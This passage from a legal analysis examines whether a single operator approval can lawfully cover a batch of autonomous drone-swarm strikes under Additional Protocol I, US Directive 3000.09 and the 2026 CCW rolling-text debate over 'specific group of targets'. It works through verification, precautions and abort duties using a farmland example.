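A commander who considers the advantage of the strikes as a whole should also consider their harm as a whole. If the commander assesses each strike as though the others weren't happening, the assessments can miss how small risks add up. The ICRC requires commanders to count all the harm they can reasonably foresee, including indirect harm, so separate assessments can still account for the combined risk. A commander judging a second strike that would block the family's last way out of the farmhouse has to take the first strike into account.

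### Separate targets in a village

Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats as a single objective several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. For example, an air force that found four separate barracks in a town could not bomb the whole town as a single target.

A single farmhouse is hardly a concentration of civilians, so this rule probably doesn't apply to the farmland batch. But suppose the ten vehicles are on different streets of a village, and the operator sees a shaded area marked "10" and approves it.

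She has arguably done what the article forbids, because she judged the area as a whole rather than each of the ten vehicles, and an all-or-nothing button gives her no way to treat them separately. The article applies to bombardment "by any methods or means", not only to heavy bombs. The 1996 protocol on mines extends the same prohibition to mines and booby traps, which go off one at a time when triggered, so the rule can evidently cover weapons that strike objects individually.

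On the other side, each drone flies to one vehicle, so the drones don't bombard the village or target the houses between the vehicles. The article protects whatever lies between separate objectives, and approving strikes jointly doesn't by itself increase the risk to it. Scattering mines through a village because it contains several military objectives does increase that risk, which weakens the comparison with mines. Commanders have also long approved many targets with one signature. If joint approval alone broke the rule, a target list with two separate buildings in the same city would be unlawful, however carefully the staff had examined each.

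The second argument is stronger for a list of identified vehicles, each with its own aim point. It is weaker for a class approval, because nobody has picked out the separate objectives and the swarm searches the whole village for anything that matches. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon may attack several distinct targets in one mission without the user's authorization if those targets form part of a larger, coherent military objective. They found that states had not yet settled the question.

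An air defence system scattered through a village may be one composite objective when a commander assesses the advantage of destroying it. But the commander must still aim the drones at the radar and each launcher, rather than treat the whole village as one target.

An attack that isn't directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate anywhere, including on the farmland. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Approving "military vehicles in this square" could therefore be unlawful if the operator has good reason to expect farm trucks there that the software would mistake for military ones.

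### What the approval would have to cover

By the ICRC's way of counting attacks, one click is enough only if someone has grounds for regarding each of the ten strikes as lawful. An average match score of 0.925 doesn't provide those grounds for the strike on the truck. It is less clear whether the operator must make every judgement herself. Boulanin and colleagues describe one view in which a single person, usually the commander, is responsible, and another in which several people in the chain of command can share the responsibility. If they can share it, analysts' files like those behind NATO's target list could support an approval, but no such files exist for targets a swarm has newly detected.

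Article 36, and Roff and Moyes, take a position that requires a human to judge each attack and be able to act on the result, if the ten strikes amount to several attacks. A screen with a partial veto lets the operator act on each judgement separately, but one with an all-or-nothing button doesn't. Even if the batch is one attack, they don't consider it human control when an operator presses a button at a computer's prompt without understanding what it will do.

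Under the broadest reading, the operator or her commander could make one proportionality assessment for the entire batch. The duty to verify still covers all the objectives to be attacked, so a single assessment saves less work than it seems to. If one of ten strikes is aimed at a farmer's truck, treating the ten as one attack doesn't make the truck a military objective, regardless of the military value of the other nine targets.

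The readings differ more sharply once the swarm starts replanning. Boulanin and colleagues note that a new attack presumably needs new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one may not. They add that the two are hard to tell apart when a user changes a weapon's instructions. If the operator holds the strike on the truck until the camera picture improves, releasing it later might count as resuming the same attack. But she waited for a better picture, so it would make little sense to rely on the old assessment.

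The vehicle that the freed drone finds behind the barn is a harder case. On the ICRC's count, a strike on it would be an eleventh attack, and an operator who approved a class of targets at noon must have accounted for it then. Under the broadest reading, the strike could be part of the same attack on the same unit, and the swarm could keep adding targets until it had destroyed the unit. Roff and Moyes would consider this the stretching of "attack" they warned about.

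## Can one approval satisfy the duty of precaution for every target?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires precautions before ten drones hit ten objects, whether or not the strikes count as one attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are lawful, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians low. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians less. They must warn civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The article also repeats the proportionality rule, and how that rule applies depends largely on whether the ten strikes form one attack.

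A joint decision suits some of these duties better than others. An operator can compare targets more easily with all ten in view, but each one has to be verified separately.

Most of the duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry them out. Sari finds that state practice has since moved away from that view, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. The British manual extends the duties even to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion in how they attack. An operator who can accept, reject or veto strikes has such discretion, so she shares the duties with the commander who sent the swarm.

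### The four elements of verification

Sari divides verification, which Article 57 treats as one task, into four elements. For the truck beside the farmhouse, information gathering could mean filming it with a drone while an analyst finds out who drives it. Reliability assessment means judging how good that information is, for example whether the picture is sharp and recent, and whether the enemy could have staged the scene. Legal characterization means deciding whether the facts make the truck a military objective and whether any other rule still protects it. Individuation means confirming that the truck the drone is about to hit is the one people assessed.

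The article expressly mentions only legal characterization. Sari derives the other elements from its wording and drafting history. Verifying a claim requires evidence and a judgment about how far to trust that evidence, and attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked".

The last phrase also ties the duty to specific objects. In Sari's example, a commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International appeal judges reasoned the same way when Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place. The judges insisted on a case-by-case assessment. An operator who approves a shaded area on a map likewise can't rely on the area's designation to justify each strike inside it.

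The truck's match score of 0.70 helps somewhat with the first two elements but very little with the third. A tank is a military objective by nature, so recognizing one is nearly enough to establish its status, but a truck usually becomes a military objective only through its use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. Even a perfect match to the truck's outline doesn't show whether it is carrying fuel today.

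One approval can therefore be based on ten verifications, but it can't replace them. The operator doesn't have to carry out all four elements herself, since analysts, other soldiers and sensors can contribute. But if nobody has established what the truck is used for, it remains unverified even when it is in a batch with nine tanks.

Verification also continues after approval. The British manual requires forces to review target lists constantly, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list doesn't discharge the duty. Sari explains that a validation board judges only what is in a target's folder, perhaps weeks before the strike, so forces must still match the folder to a real object through positive identification. When they pursue a target they have just found, they maintain that match by tracking the target continuously.

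A swarm has to keep track of each approved target between the operator's click and the impact. If one of the approved tanks drives behind a barn and an armoured vehicle comes out on the other side, the drone must confirm that it is the same tank. The Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him, and the same precaution makes sense for a vehicle.

### Before the drones search, or after?

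The ICRC wants people to finish their legal assessments before they activate an autonomous weapon, but Sari argues that they can't complete verification at that point. Suppose an operator approves "military vehicles in this square" at noon, and a truck arrives at four. At noon she can decide that military trucks are lawful targets, approve the profile and set the threshold, but nobody can single out a truck that hasn't arrived. If no human is watching at four, the drone has to single it out.

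The Israeli Harpy is one example of how people and a weapon can divide the work. It flies to an area, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile radars. On Sari's analysis, people complete the legal characterization before launch, when they decide which radars belong in the library. The weapon then gathers information, assesses the match and picks out the particular radar it dives on. Its share of the work is modest because the signal it detects is the same feature that defines the target, and because it strikes once it confirms a match instead of following the target for a long time.

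Sari bases a second hypothetical case on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognize targets from their appearance. In this case, a similar weapon searches for several kinds of target whose positions nobody knows at launch. It has to rely on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant facts and track its target until impact. If it also adjusted those features by itself, it might begin to redefine the category that people had approved.

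The farmland swarm is closer to the second case. Shape and heat are good evidence that a tank is a lawful target, but they don't reliably show whether the truck is one.

*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter account of the argument, adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own commitments. The ICRC requires attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and considers advance instructions insufficient on their own. But it also says that the attack begins at activation. Everything after activation therefore happens during the attack, so someone or something must keep evaluating information, and the machine does this in a weapon that selects its own targets.

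Sari also doubts that the ICRC can separate technical tasks, which it lets machines perform, from legal judgements, which it reserves for people. Software that matches a vehicle with a profile to a required level of confidence does part of what Article 57 requires. If people had to complete every legal determination before activation, and individual targets can be singled out only afterwards, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Yet the ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

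He would instead let machines perform any of the four elements that they can perform to the standard the law demands of people. He argues that Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide on attacks without specifying what tools they must use. Software could even apply the rule that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt, by holding fire below a set level of confidence.

The ICRC has a partial answer. It says humans must judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. A person could make that judgement at noon for tanks in an area without civilians, and the ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration would make it easier. This answers the charge that the ICRC's view outlaws every autonomous weapon. But the person would have verified a process, not the particular vehicle, and Sari's reading of the article's wording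 is more convincing.

Boulanin and colleagues describe a similar division among states. Some regard the limits on automation as technical and think better software will reduce them, while others think people will always have to make these judgements. Both sides expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

Approving strikes on "military vehicles" on the farmland from noon until six does not satisfy the duty of precaution under either view. The ICRC's standard rules it out because farm trucks might match the target profile. Under Sari's standard, the drone has to establish at four o'clock what the truck is used for, and its camera can't do that.

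The dispute matters less when the operator approves a list of ten vehicles already in view, because people can complete the first three elements before she approves it. Only individuation has to continue until impact.

Sari describes three ways to deal with duties that arise after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a human with the information she needs, but that slows the attack. It can make the legal judgement itself, although current systems aren't sophisticated enough to judge proportionality. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian property. Because a farmhouse is civilian property, this last rule would probably spare the truck every time, but one strike in ten would be called off. In a village, it might stop the whole batch.

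### How hard must the attacker try?

The duty to do "everything feasible" concerns the attackers' effort rather than the result. An early draft of the Protocol would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives, but the British delegate called this unrealistic, and states settled on feasibility instead. An operator can comply with the duty and still hit a farmer's truck, if she and the others involved did what they could. If she approves ten strikes without reading them, she can violate the duty even if all ten targets turn out to be tanks.

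A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Sari lists military considerations such as the danger to troops who would have to collect more information and competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. The duty therefore doesn't require a commander to send a patrol across a minefield to look under the truck's tarpaulin. But if a drone is already circling overhead, taking another picture involves little added risk or effort.

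States disagree about how certain the attacker must be. Under the earlier assumption, the truck has a 60% chance of being a correct target and each tank has a 98% chance. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, so the truck would pass that part of the test. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and 60% hardly meets that standard. The British manual protects the target in cases of "substantial doubt", and a 40% chance of error looks substantial. The United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith and based on more than speculation, and the truck could pass or fail that test. An ICRC commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if doubt is slight, so the operator would have to check even the tanks again. This comparison is rough because only Norway's test translates easily into a percentage.

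Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of misidentifying the target. This is a good reason not to use the same cut-off of 0.65 for every target in a batch. A truck beside an occupied house should need stronger evidence than a tank in an empty field, because hitting the wrong vehicle beside the house would usually endanger more people.

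### When the commander chose the deadline

If an operator needs 30 seconds to review each target, reviewing ten takes five minutes. Suppose the swarm allows only 90 seconds for all ten, and the commander later argues that reviewing each target separately wasn't feasible. That is true for one person, but the commander chose the swarm, the size of the batch and the number of people reviewing it.

The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't by itself justify skipping a feasible precaution, and that the precautions to consider include those that another weapon or method would have allowed. It specifically mentions weapons that select and strike targets too fast for a person to intervene. If another weapon is feasible and would let a person prevent harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it.

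This moves part of the question back to the planning stage. Four reviewers could divide the ten targets so that none had more than three, and finish in 90 seconds. The commander could also send the strikes in two waves, or leave doubtful vehicles for later. An official committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. A commander who could have assigned four reviewers but assigned only one can't blame the shortage on circumstances.

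If the fault is in the plan, the operator may not be to blame. She can only do what is feasible once the drones are in the air, but she can usually reject a strike she hasn't had time to assess.

The military argument for speed is that a slow check can amount to calling off the attack. If the nine armoured vehicles will reach a wood in two minutes, a five-minute review will finish too late to strike them. Sari accepts that human involvement can prevent machine errors, and that the law requires it where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But he denies that the duty always requires it. If human review would hinder the attack far more than it would protect civilians, he would allow a machine to perform all four elements of verification. He would still require that the machine can verify targets to the required standard, and that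 the benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

The two positions are closer on this point than they first appear. The ICRC asks whether a slower method was feasible, and sometimes none will be, while Sari doesn't let a commander choose speed for convenience. They differ when no human has time to assess a target but the machine can verify it well. Sari would allow the strike, while the ICRC would allow it only if people had made sure before activation that any such strike would comply with the law.

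When approving a batch, the commander also has to show which targets required haste. The armoured vehicles are heading for the wood, but a truck that has stood beside a farmhouse for weeks will probably still be there in ten minutes. The operator could release the nine other strikes and hold the truck for proper review. The truck needs the most time to check and gives the least reason to hurry. She can recognize the armoured vehicles, for which speed matters most, in seconds anyway.

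A swarm's size can make its behaviour harder to predict. The ICRC warns that the behaviour of complex swarms may be predictable only as probabilities, and doubts that a commander could then anticipate their effects. It considers such weapons likely to be unlawful by nature if they depend on machine learning. A swarm that only reassigns drones among ten approved targets is easier to predict than one that adds targets during an attack, even if both run on similar software.

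### Weapons, alternatives and warnings

The duty to choose suitable means covers the weapon, the moment and the angle of attack. Staff can make many of these choices for several targets at once. If all the drones carry the same armour-piercing warhead, a single decision to use it may be sensible for nine tanks in open ground. The same choice may be careless for the truck, because fragments could reach the farmhouse or the fuel could set it on fire. It would be better to use a smaller charge or to strike once the truck is on an empty road. An operator who can approve only the swarm's complete plan cannot take these precautions, so someone must have taken them earlier.

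An attacker's choice of means includes the design of the swarm. The ICRC says an attacker may have to prefer an autonomous weapon that allows rapid human intervention to one that doesn't. If a commander has two swarms of equal range and firepower, and only one lets the operator recall a single drone, the commander would need a good reason to use the other near a farmhouse.

The duty to choose the less harmful target favours a joint decision, because it requires comparing at least two targets. In the earlier example of an air defence system, the truck carries the generator for a radar. If destroying the radar vehicle in the open field would disable the system just as reliably, the attacker must strike that vehicle instead of the truck. An operator who sees both targets can notice this, while one who answers separate prompts might approve both strikes without realizing that one would be enough.

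But the best alternative may be missing from the batch. The swarm might have left out a power line on the far side of the field because nobody gave it a profile for power lines. Sari points out that when a weapon chooses among several targets, people can't fully meet this duty before it has ranked them. If the software ranks targets only by match score and distance, nobody has compared the danger to civilians. A single "accept all" button also prevents the operator from choosing between targets when they otherwise could.

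One warning can cover several strikes, so the duty to warn doesn't require ten separate decisions. It applies only to attacks that may affect civilians, which on the farmland means the strike on the truck. Warning the family might alert the crews of the armoured vehicles, and the attacker could fairly argue that circumstances didn't permit a warning. That argument is weaker after the first nine explosions, because the enemy then already knows about the attack. If the truck strike can wait, a drone might warn the family and give them time to leave, though the driver might leave too. The commander gives up that possibility by approving all ten strikes for the same moment.

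Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts would build warnings and fail-safe mechanisms into the weapons, while others don't accept such features as substitutes for human evaluation. The ICRC agrees that technical features alone don't fulfil the duty of precaution. For example, a loudspeaker warning three seconds before impact wouldn't give people time to leave.

### Stopping one strike, or all ten

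Suppose the operator approved the strike on the truck for good reasons, and twenty seconds later a drone's camera shows children climbing into it. The duty to cancel or suspend the strike now applies, however careful she was when she approved it. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization, explains that attackers can't rely only on their earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

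New information usually concerns only one target. The law can't require the operator to let the truck strike proceed for the sake of nine lawful strikes, because they don't make a strike on children lawful. She therefore needs a command that can stop the truck's drone. If the interface lets her stop that drone alone, she can spare the children and continue the rest of the attack. If she can only stop the whole attack, she has to do that. If she can do neither, she can't perform the duty, even though she knows the strike has become unlawful.

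She may not carry on with the strike on the truck even if the ten strikes count as one attack. Article 57 would then require her to cancel or suspend "the attack", which literally means all ten strikes. Under a more sensible reading, she could remove the unlawful part and continue with the rest.

The difference between a command that stops one strike and a command that stops the whole batch matters more as batches grow. Suppose each strike independently has a 5% chance that new facts will require the operator to stop it. In a batch of ten, the chance that at least one needs stopping is about 40%. If she can stop strikes individually, she loses an average of half a strike per batch. If she can only stop everything, she loses an average of four. In a batch of fifty, she would have to stop everything about 92% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show that an operator who can't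 stop single strikes must often either cancel the whole batch or let an unlawful strike proceed. She might be tempted to let it proceed because stopping it would also cancel all the lawful strikes.

The law doesn't ban artillery just because a gunner can't recall a shell in flight. But an attacker has to settle more before release when he can correct less afterward. A shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may circle for much longer as the situation changes. Engineers can also give a drone a radio so that it can be recalled. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to let a human monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this should at least destroy or disable itself when it no longer serves its purpose.

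The operator also has to learn about the new facts. The duty in Article 57 depends on what "becomes apparent". On Sari's reading of verification, a commander cannot avoid that duty by keeping pictures off the operator's screen, because attackers must keep collecting and assessing information up to the strike, as far as feasible. If the drone's camera has recorded the children, showing the footage to the operator was probably feasible.

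Software can supplement a human supervisor's attention. The Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, abandons its attack if the radar stops transmitting, and a drone could similarly turn away when it detects people near a vehicle. But it would react only to the dangers its designers anticipated, so the swarm still needs an abort command that a human can send.

### Three versions of the batch

Whether one approval can satisfy the duty of precaution for every target depends on what people did before it and what the operator can see. An operator might accept the same ten strikes with one click in three different situations. In the first, people verified each target before launch. In the second, the swarm found the targets, and the operator reviews each one on screen before she accepts the batch. In the third, the swarm found the targets, and the screen shows only the number 10.

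| Duty | Verified by people beforehand | Reviewed one by one on screen | Shown only as a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify each target | Met if the evidence is current and each drone finds the right object | Probably met for the tanks; met for the truck only with more evidence | Not met for the truck; disputed for the tanks |
| Choose means that reduce harm | Met if staff chose the weapon and timing for each target | Doubtful unless the operator can change or delay a strike | Not met for the truck unless someone planned for the farmhouse |
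| Choose the less harmful target | Met if staff compared the alternatives | Doubtful, because she sees only what the swarm proposes | Not met unless the software compares the danger to civilians |
| Warn where possible | Staff can plan a warning | She can see who needs one, but may have little time | Doubtful, because she doesn't know about the family |
| Cancel or suspend | Depends on current pictures and a usable stop command | The same, though she is more likely to notice a change | Doubtful even with a stop command, because she can't see what changed |

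In the first version, the click adds little to the verification and doesn't need to, because analysts have already gathered and tested the evidence and a lawyer or commander has judged each target's status. The weak point is that this information may be out of date. If the file on the truck is three weeks old, the truck may now belong to someone else, and a drone that flies to the old coordinates will strike whatever is parked there. A final check just before impact has to confirm that the vehicle there is the same truck and that the reasons for attacking it still hold.

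The second version has fresher information but gives people less time to judge it. The operator can probably recognize the tanks in the few seconds she has for each target. For the truck she needs facts that aren't in the picture, and if she can't get them in time she should remove it. If the strikes go ahead unless she vetoes them, she would also fail to verify any target she hadn't reached when the countdown ended. She also needs to be able to act on what she sees, so this version meets the duties only if she can veto individual targets or is willing to reject all ten.

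Opinions differ most on the third version, which is strongest if the truck and the farmhouse are removed. On Sari's view, software that reliably recognizes tanks could then verify all nine by itself if a human check would have been too burdensome. The ICRC could accept the same strikes if people had made sure beforehand that nothing else in the area would trigger a strike. The operator's click would satisfy neither Sari nor the ICRC, because she learned nothing about any target before she pressed the button.

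With the truck back in the batch, the third version fails, because the software hasn't established what the truck is used for and nobody else has tried. It would also be hard to believe that review wasn't feasible, since the drone had already photographed the truck and the designers only had to put the picture on the operator's screen.

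## What do US policy and the draft international rules say about groups of targets?

The duty of precaution applies whatever weapon an attacker uses. American policy and the rules that states are drafting at the United Nations add requirements for autonomous weapons. Under both, a weapon does not count as autonomous if a person has picked its targets, and the person may pick a group of targets. Whether the extra requirements apply to a batch of ten strikes therefore depends on what it means to pick a group.

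### "Specific target groups" in American policy

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and strike targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive defines an operator as a person, so software can't make that selection. Sari takes these definitions from the January 2023 version. His August 2026 paper treats that version as current, so the Pentagon had probably not revised it by then.

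Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, but the directive requires both kinds to allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

If the operator over the farmland accepts a list of ten vehicles, the ten are individual targets, and whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on whether she selected them. The directive's glossary describes target selection as the determination that a target or group is to be engaged, so it doesn't matter who found the vehicles. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track, identify and rank possible targets and point them out, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The swarm does roughly this until she clicks. Under the glossary's wording, she has selected all ten, even if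 she saw only the figure "10" on a map.

The reference to groups matters when nobody selects the targets individually. A crew firing a salvo of radar-guided missiles, for example, may select only the group, and an operator could likewise select a column of nine vehicles beside a hedge. Approving strikes on any armoured vehicles in a given map square until six o'clock is a different kind of choice, because the square may be empty when the operator makes it. The directive doesn't define a target group, but if any category qualified, the word "specific" would have no purpose and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

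Missiles that find their target after launch support the narrower reading. The United States told the UN talks in 2025 that an operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to lock on to the intended target. Sari adds that if the crew lets the missile attack any member of a class within a search area, the missile begins to select targets itself. By that logic, approving a class of targets makes the swarm autonomous, while approving a visible column probably doesn't. The directive leaves open what happens if the farmer's truck joins the column behind the ninth vehicle.

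### Two words in Geneva

States have discussed the same boundary for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts was to agree by consensus on elements for a possible future instrument. It worked from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without the operator intervening.

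Under the first sentence of a subparagraph that follows, dating from December 2025, a system still fits the description even if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. For example, a swarm still fits if a human wrote its target profile for tanks. The second sentence, which Sari traces to 5 March 2026, excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack chose "the specific target(s)" it would engage. By 5 June, the exclusion required those people to determine "the specific target or group of targets".

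The exclusion in the March wording clearly covered a missile fired at one chosen tank. The June wording could also cover a swarm sent against a column. An excluded system is still subject to the law of armed conflict, so someone would still have to verify that the truck is a lawful target. But the elements written for autonomous weapons would no longer apply, including human judgement and control suited to the situation, and functions that are adequately predictable and explainable.

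In August the Chair suggested inserting "specific" before "group of targets" as well. This led to a long argument over word order, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Panama and Colombia joined the ICRC in asking for "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh said that a "specific group of targets" could let the system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas its preferred wording required a human to have determined each one. Mexico proposed deleting "group of".

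The Chair rejected the proposed wording. He said the word "group" would be unnecessary if every member had to be a specific target, and that he had chosen his own wording deliberately. South Korea and Japan also found the proposed wording redundant. The redundancy was intentional, because it would have required someone to choose every member of a group.

Suppose the truck is among the nine armoured vehicles when the operator orders a strike on the column. Under Bangladesh's wording, the exclusion applies only if a human has determined that the truck itself is a target. Under the Chair's wording, it may be enough that the operator identified the column. If another vehicle joins the column on the road, nobody has determined that it is a specific target, but the swarm might still treat it as part of the specific group.

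On the final evening, the Chair put his interpretation on the record, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. He said a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides which objects to engage within a category or class, he said, the first sentence applies and the system stays within the description. He invited comments. Only Turkey spoke, and it said it was not addressing that paragraph.

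The interpretation covers "armoured vehicles in this square", which is a class, but it works less well for a formation that outnumbers the drones. If an operator sends six drones against nine vehicles, she has determined the formation, but the swarm decides which six vehicles to strike. With a drone for every vehicle, the swarm would only have to decide which drone strikes which vehicle.

### Does a quick click take a swarm out of the rules?

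The exclusion creates an obvious loophole. A company could build a swarm that finds its own targets and proposes ten strikes, which an operator approves by pressing a button after two seconds. The company could then say that personnel had determined the specific group, so the rules for autonomous weapons don't apply. The elements meant to preserve human judgement would not cover the swarm, even though humans had contributed almost nothing to the decision.

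Sari addresses a version of this worry in his article for the Lieber Institute. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets without a human, it might no longer count once a person nominally performs one of those functions. He therefore proposes dropping "identify" and treating identification as part of selection. The experts made this change in May 2025 but restored the word in December, and the Chair still used all three verbs on the final evening.

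Sari's change would make it harder to avoid the rules by having a human confirm one small step. It leaves open how much thought a selection requires. He describes selection as narrowing a pool of candidates by applying criteria, which may answer this. An operator who accepts all ten proposals unread hasn't narrowed the pool, so on that view she hasn't selected anything. The company could reply that keeping all ten is also a choice, which is more convincing if she could have removed the truck than if the screen offered only "accept all" and "reject all".

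He also defends the exclusion itself, arguing that a boundary drawn at the choice of the specific target matches the law because people can complete verification before launch only for an object they have chosen. This is a good argument for the March wording but a weaker one for the later wording, because someone can determine a column without assessing every vehicle in it.

The Chair's interpretation addresses the objection more directly. If personnel must determine the group "themselves", accepting a machine's list unread seems to fall short, while examining and accepting each entry probably qualifies. A recorded understanding helps with interpretation, but it has less force than the agreed text itself. It also doesn't explain how a court could distinguish an operator who examined the list from one who didn't, since both may leave identical entries in the log.

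Ireland raised another loophole, which is that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed that the people involved should also have to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack, and the Chair partly adopted this by adding "and the moment of engagement". An operator who approves ten vehicles at noon and lets the swarm strike at any time before six would then not meet the condition. The change does little to prevent careless approval of strikes that follow immediately. It may not have lasted, since three days later the Chair said that he was still reconsidering the paragraph.

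A broader description also has a drawback. Czechia feared that it would cover air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming missiles, which have to work under strict time limits, so it wanted to distinguish between setting criteria in advance and determining a specific target or group. New Zealand accepted an exclusion if states read it narrowly and didn't treat excluded systems as exempt from safeguards that would otherwise apply. This last condition is the best protection against the trick, because a company gains less from the button if human judgement is required either way. US policy already requires it either way, though a semi-autonomous weapon still avoids the senior review.

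### Silence is not a selection

Under management by exception, a swarm can strike without the operator pressing anything. US policy counts weapons that an operator supervises and can override as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further input. This fairly clearly covers a swarm that proposes ten targets of its own and strikes when the countdown ends, however closely the operator watches.

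Replacing the countdown with an "accept" button can therefore turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one, even if the operator spends less time reviewing the targets than before. The button still has some value, since the swarm can't strike if she falls asleep before pressing it.

The UN text is less explicit, but the Chair's interpretation supports the same conclusion. He said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed to do. A swarm that strikes when nobody answers can evidently act without human intervention. An operator's silence can't determine the targets, even if she has studied all ten, agrees with each and believes she is determining the group by letting the deadline pass, because the swarm would do the same if a jammer had cut the link.

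If staff chose the ten vehicles before launch and the countdown only gives the operator a last chance to call off a strike, the operator's silence doesn't undo that choice. The swarm could then qualify for the exclusion, as long as it isn't allowed to add targets. This is consistent with Turkey's statement on the final evening that human control need not be constant and direct at every phase, and that a human can authorize mission parameters in advance. The statement supports supervision by exception in general, but not treating silence as a choice of targets.

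The opening words of the UN description concern what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on how people use it for a particular attack. The same swarm could therefore fit the description in one attack but not in another.

| How the targets were picked | Under the US directive | Under the UN text, as the Chair interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose ten vehicles before launch | Semi-autonomous | Excluded |
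| The swarm proposed ten, and the operator examined and accepted each | Semi-autonomous | Probably excluded |
| The swarm proposed ten, and the operator accepted the figure "10" | Semi-autonomous on the wording | Doubtful |
| The swarm proposed ten, and nobody vetoed them | Autonomous, under an operator's supervision | Included |
| The operator approved a class of vehicles in an area | Probably autonomous | Included |

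### What states agreed in 2026

At the experts' March session, the number of states in favour of negotiating a treaty based on the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, the Chair told a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Press reports give the date as Saturday the 5th, probably because the Chair had stopped the clock on Friday evening and the talks ran into the night.

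The report describes lethal autonomous weapons, requires human control and judgement, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) calls the text non-binding, and the experts could only recommend that the convention's review conference in November endorse it. The description of autonomous weapons isn't final. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) already allowed for later changes to it, and Turkey pointed to the same reservation on the final evening of the talks.

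The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The drafting record connects only small changes to the United States. The Chair accepted its request to write "a human being" instead of "a human". It also wanted a clearer phrase than "functionally integrated" for the weapon's components, and the Chair substituted his own. A third American proposal could have mattered much more for groups of targets. According to Japan, the United States wanted to add "by setting criteria to engage a target" to the subparagraph on human contributions. If those words had gone into the exclusion, approving a class of vehicles might have been enough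 for the swarm to qualify, but under the Chair's interpretation it is not.

Two larger changes have no named author. On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained in the United Nations transcript for that day that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also softened a requirement about understanding the weapons, so that people need only be able to understand them. In the farmland batch, a screen where the operator could have looked up the truck might meet that standard even if she never looked it up.

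Russia's general position is easier to document than its edits. At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the consensus report but saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and said each state should decide for itself how humans control such weapons.

The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian and Associated Press reports, says that Russia obstructed stricter limits and that the United States also opposed binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few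 could block it. The wording on groups of targets is therefore unlikely to bind anyone before 2028, and the experts could still change it.

### Proposals to limit the number of strikes

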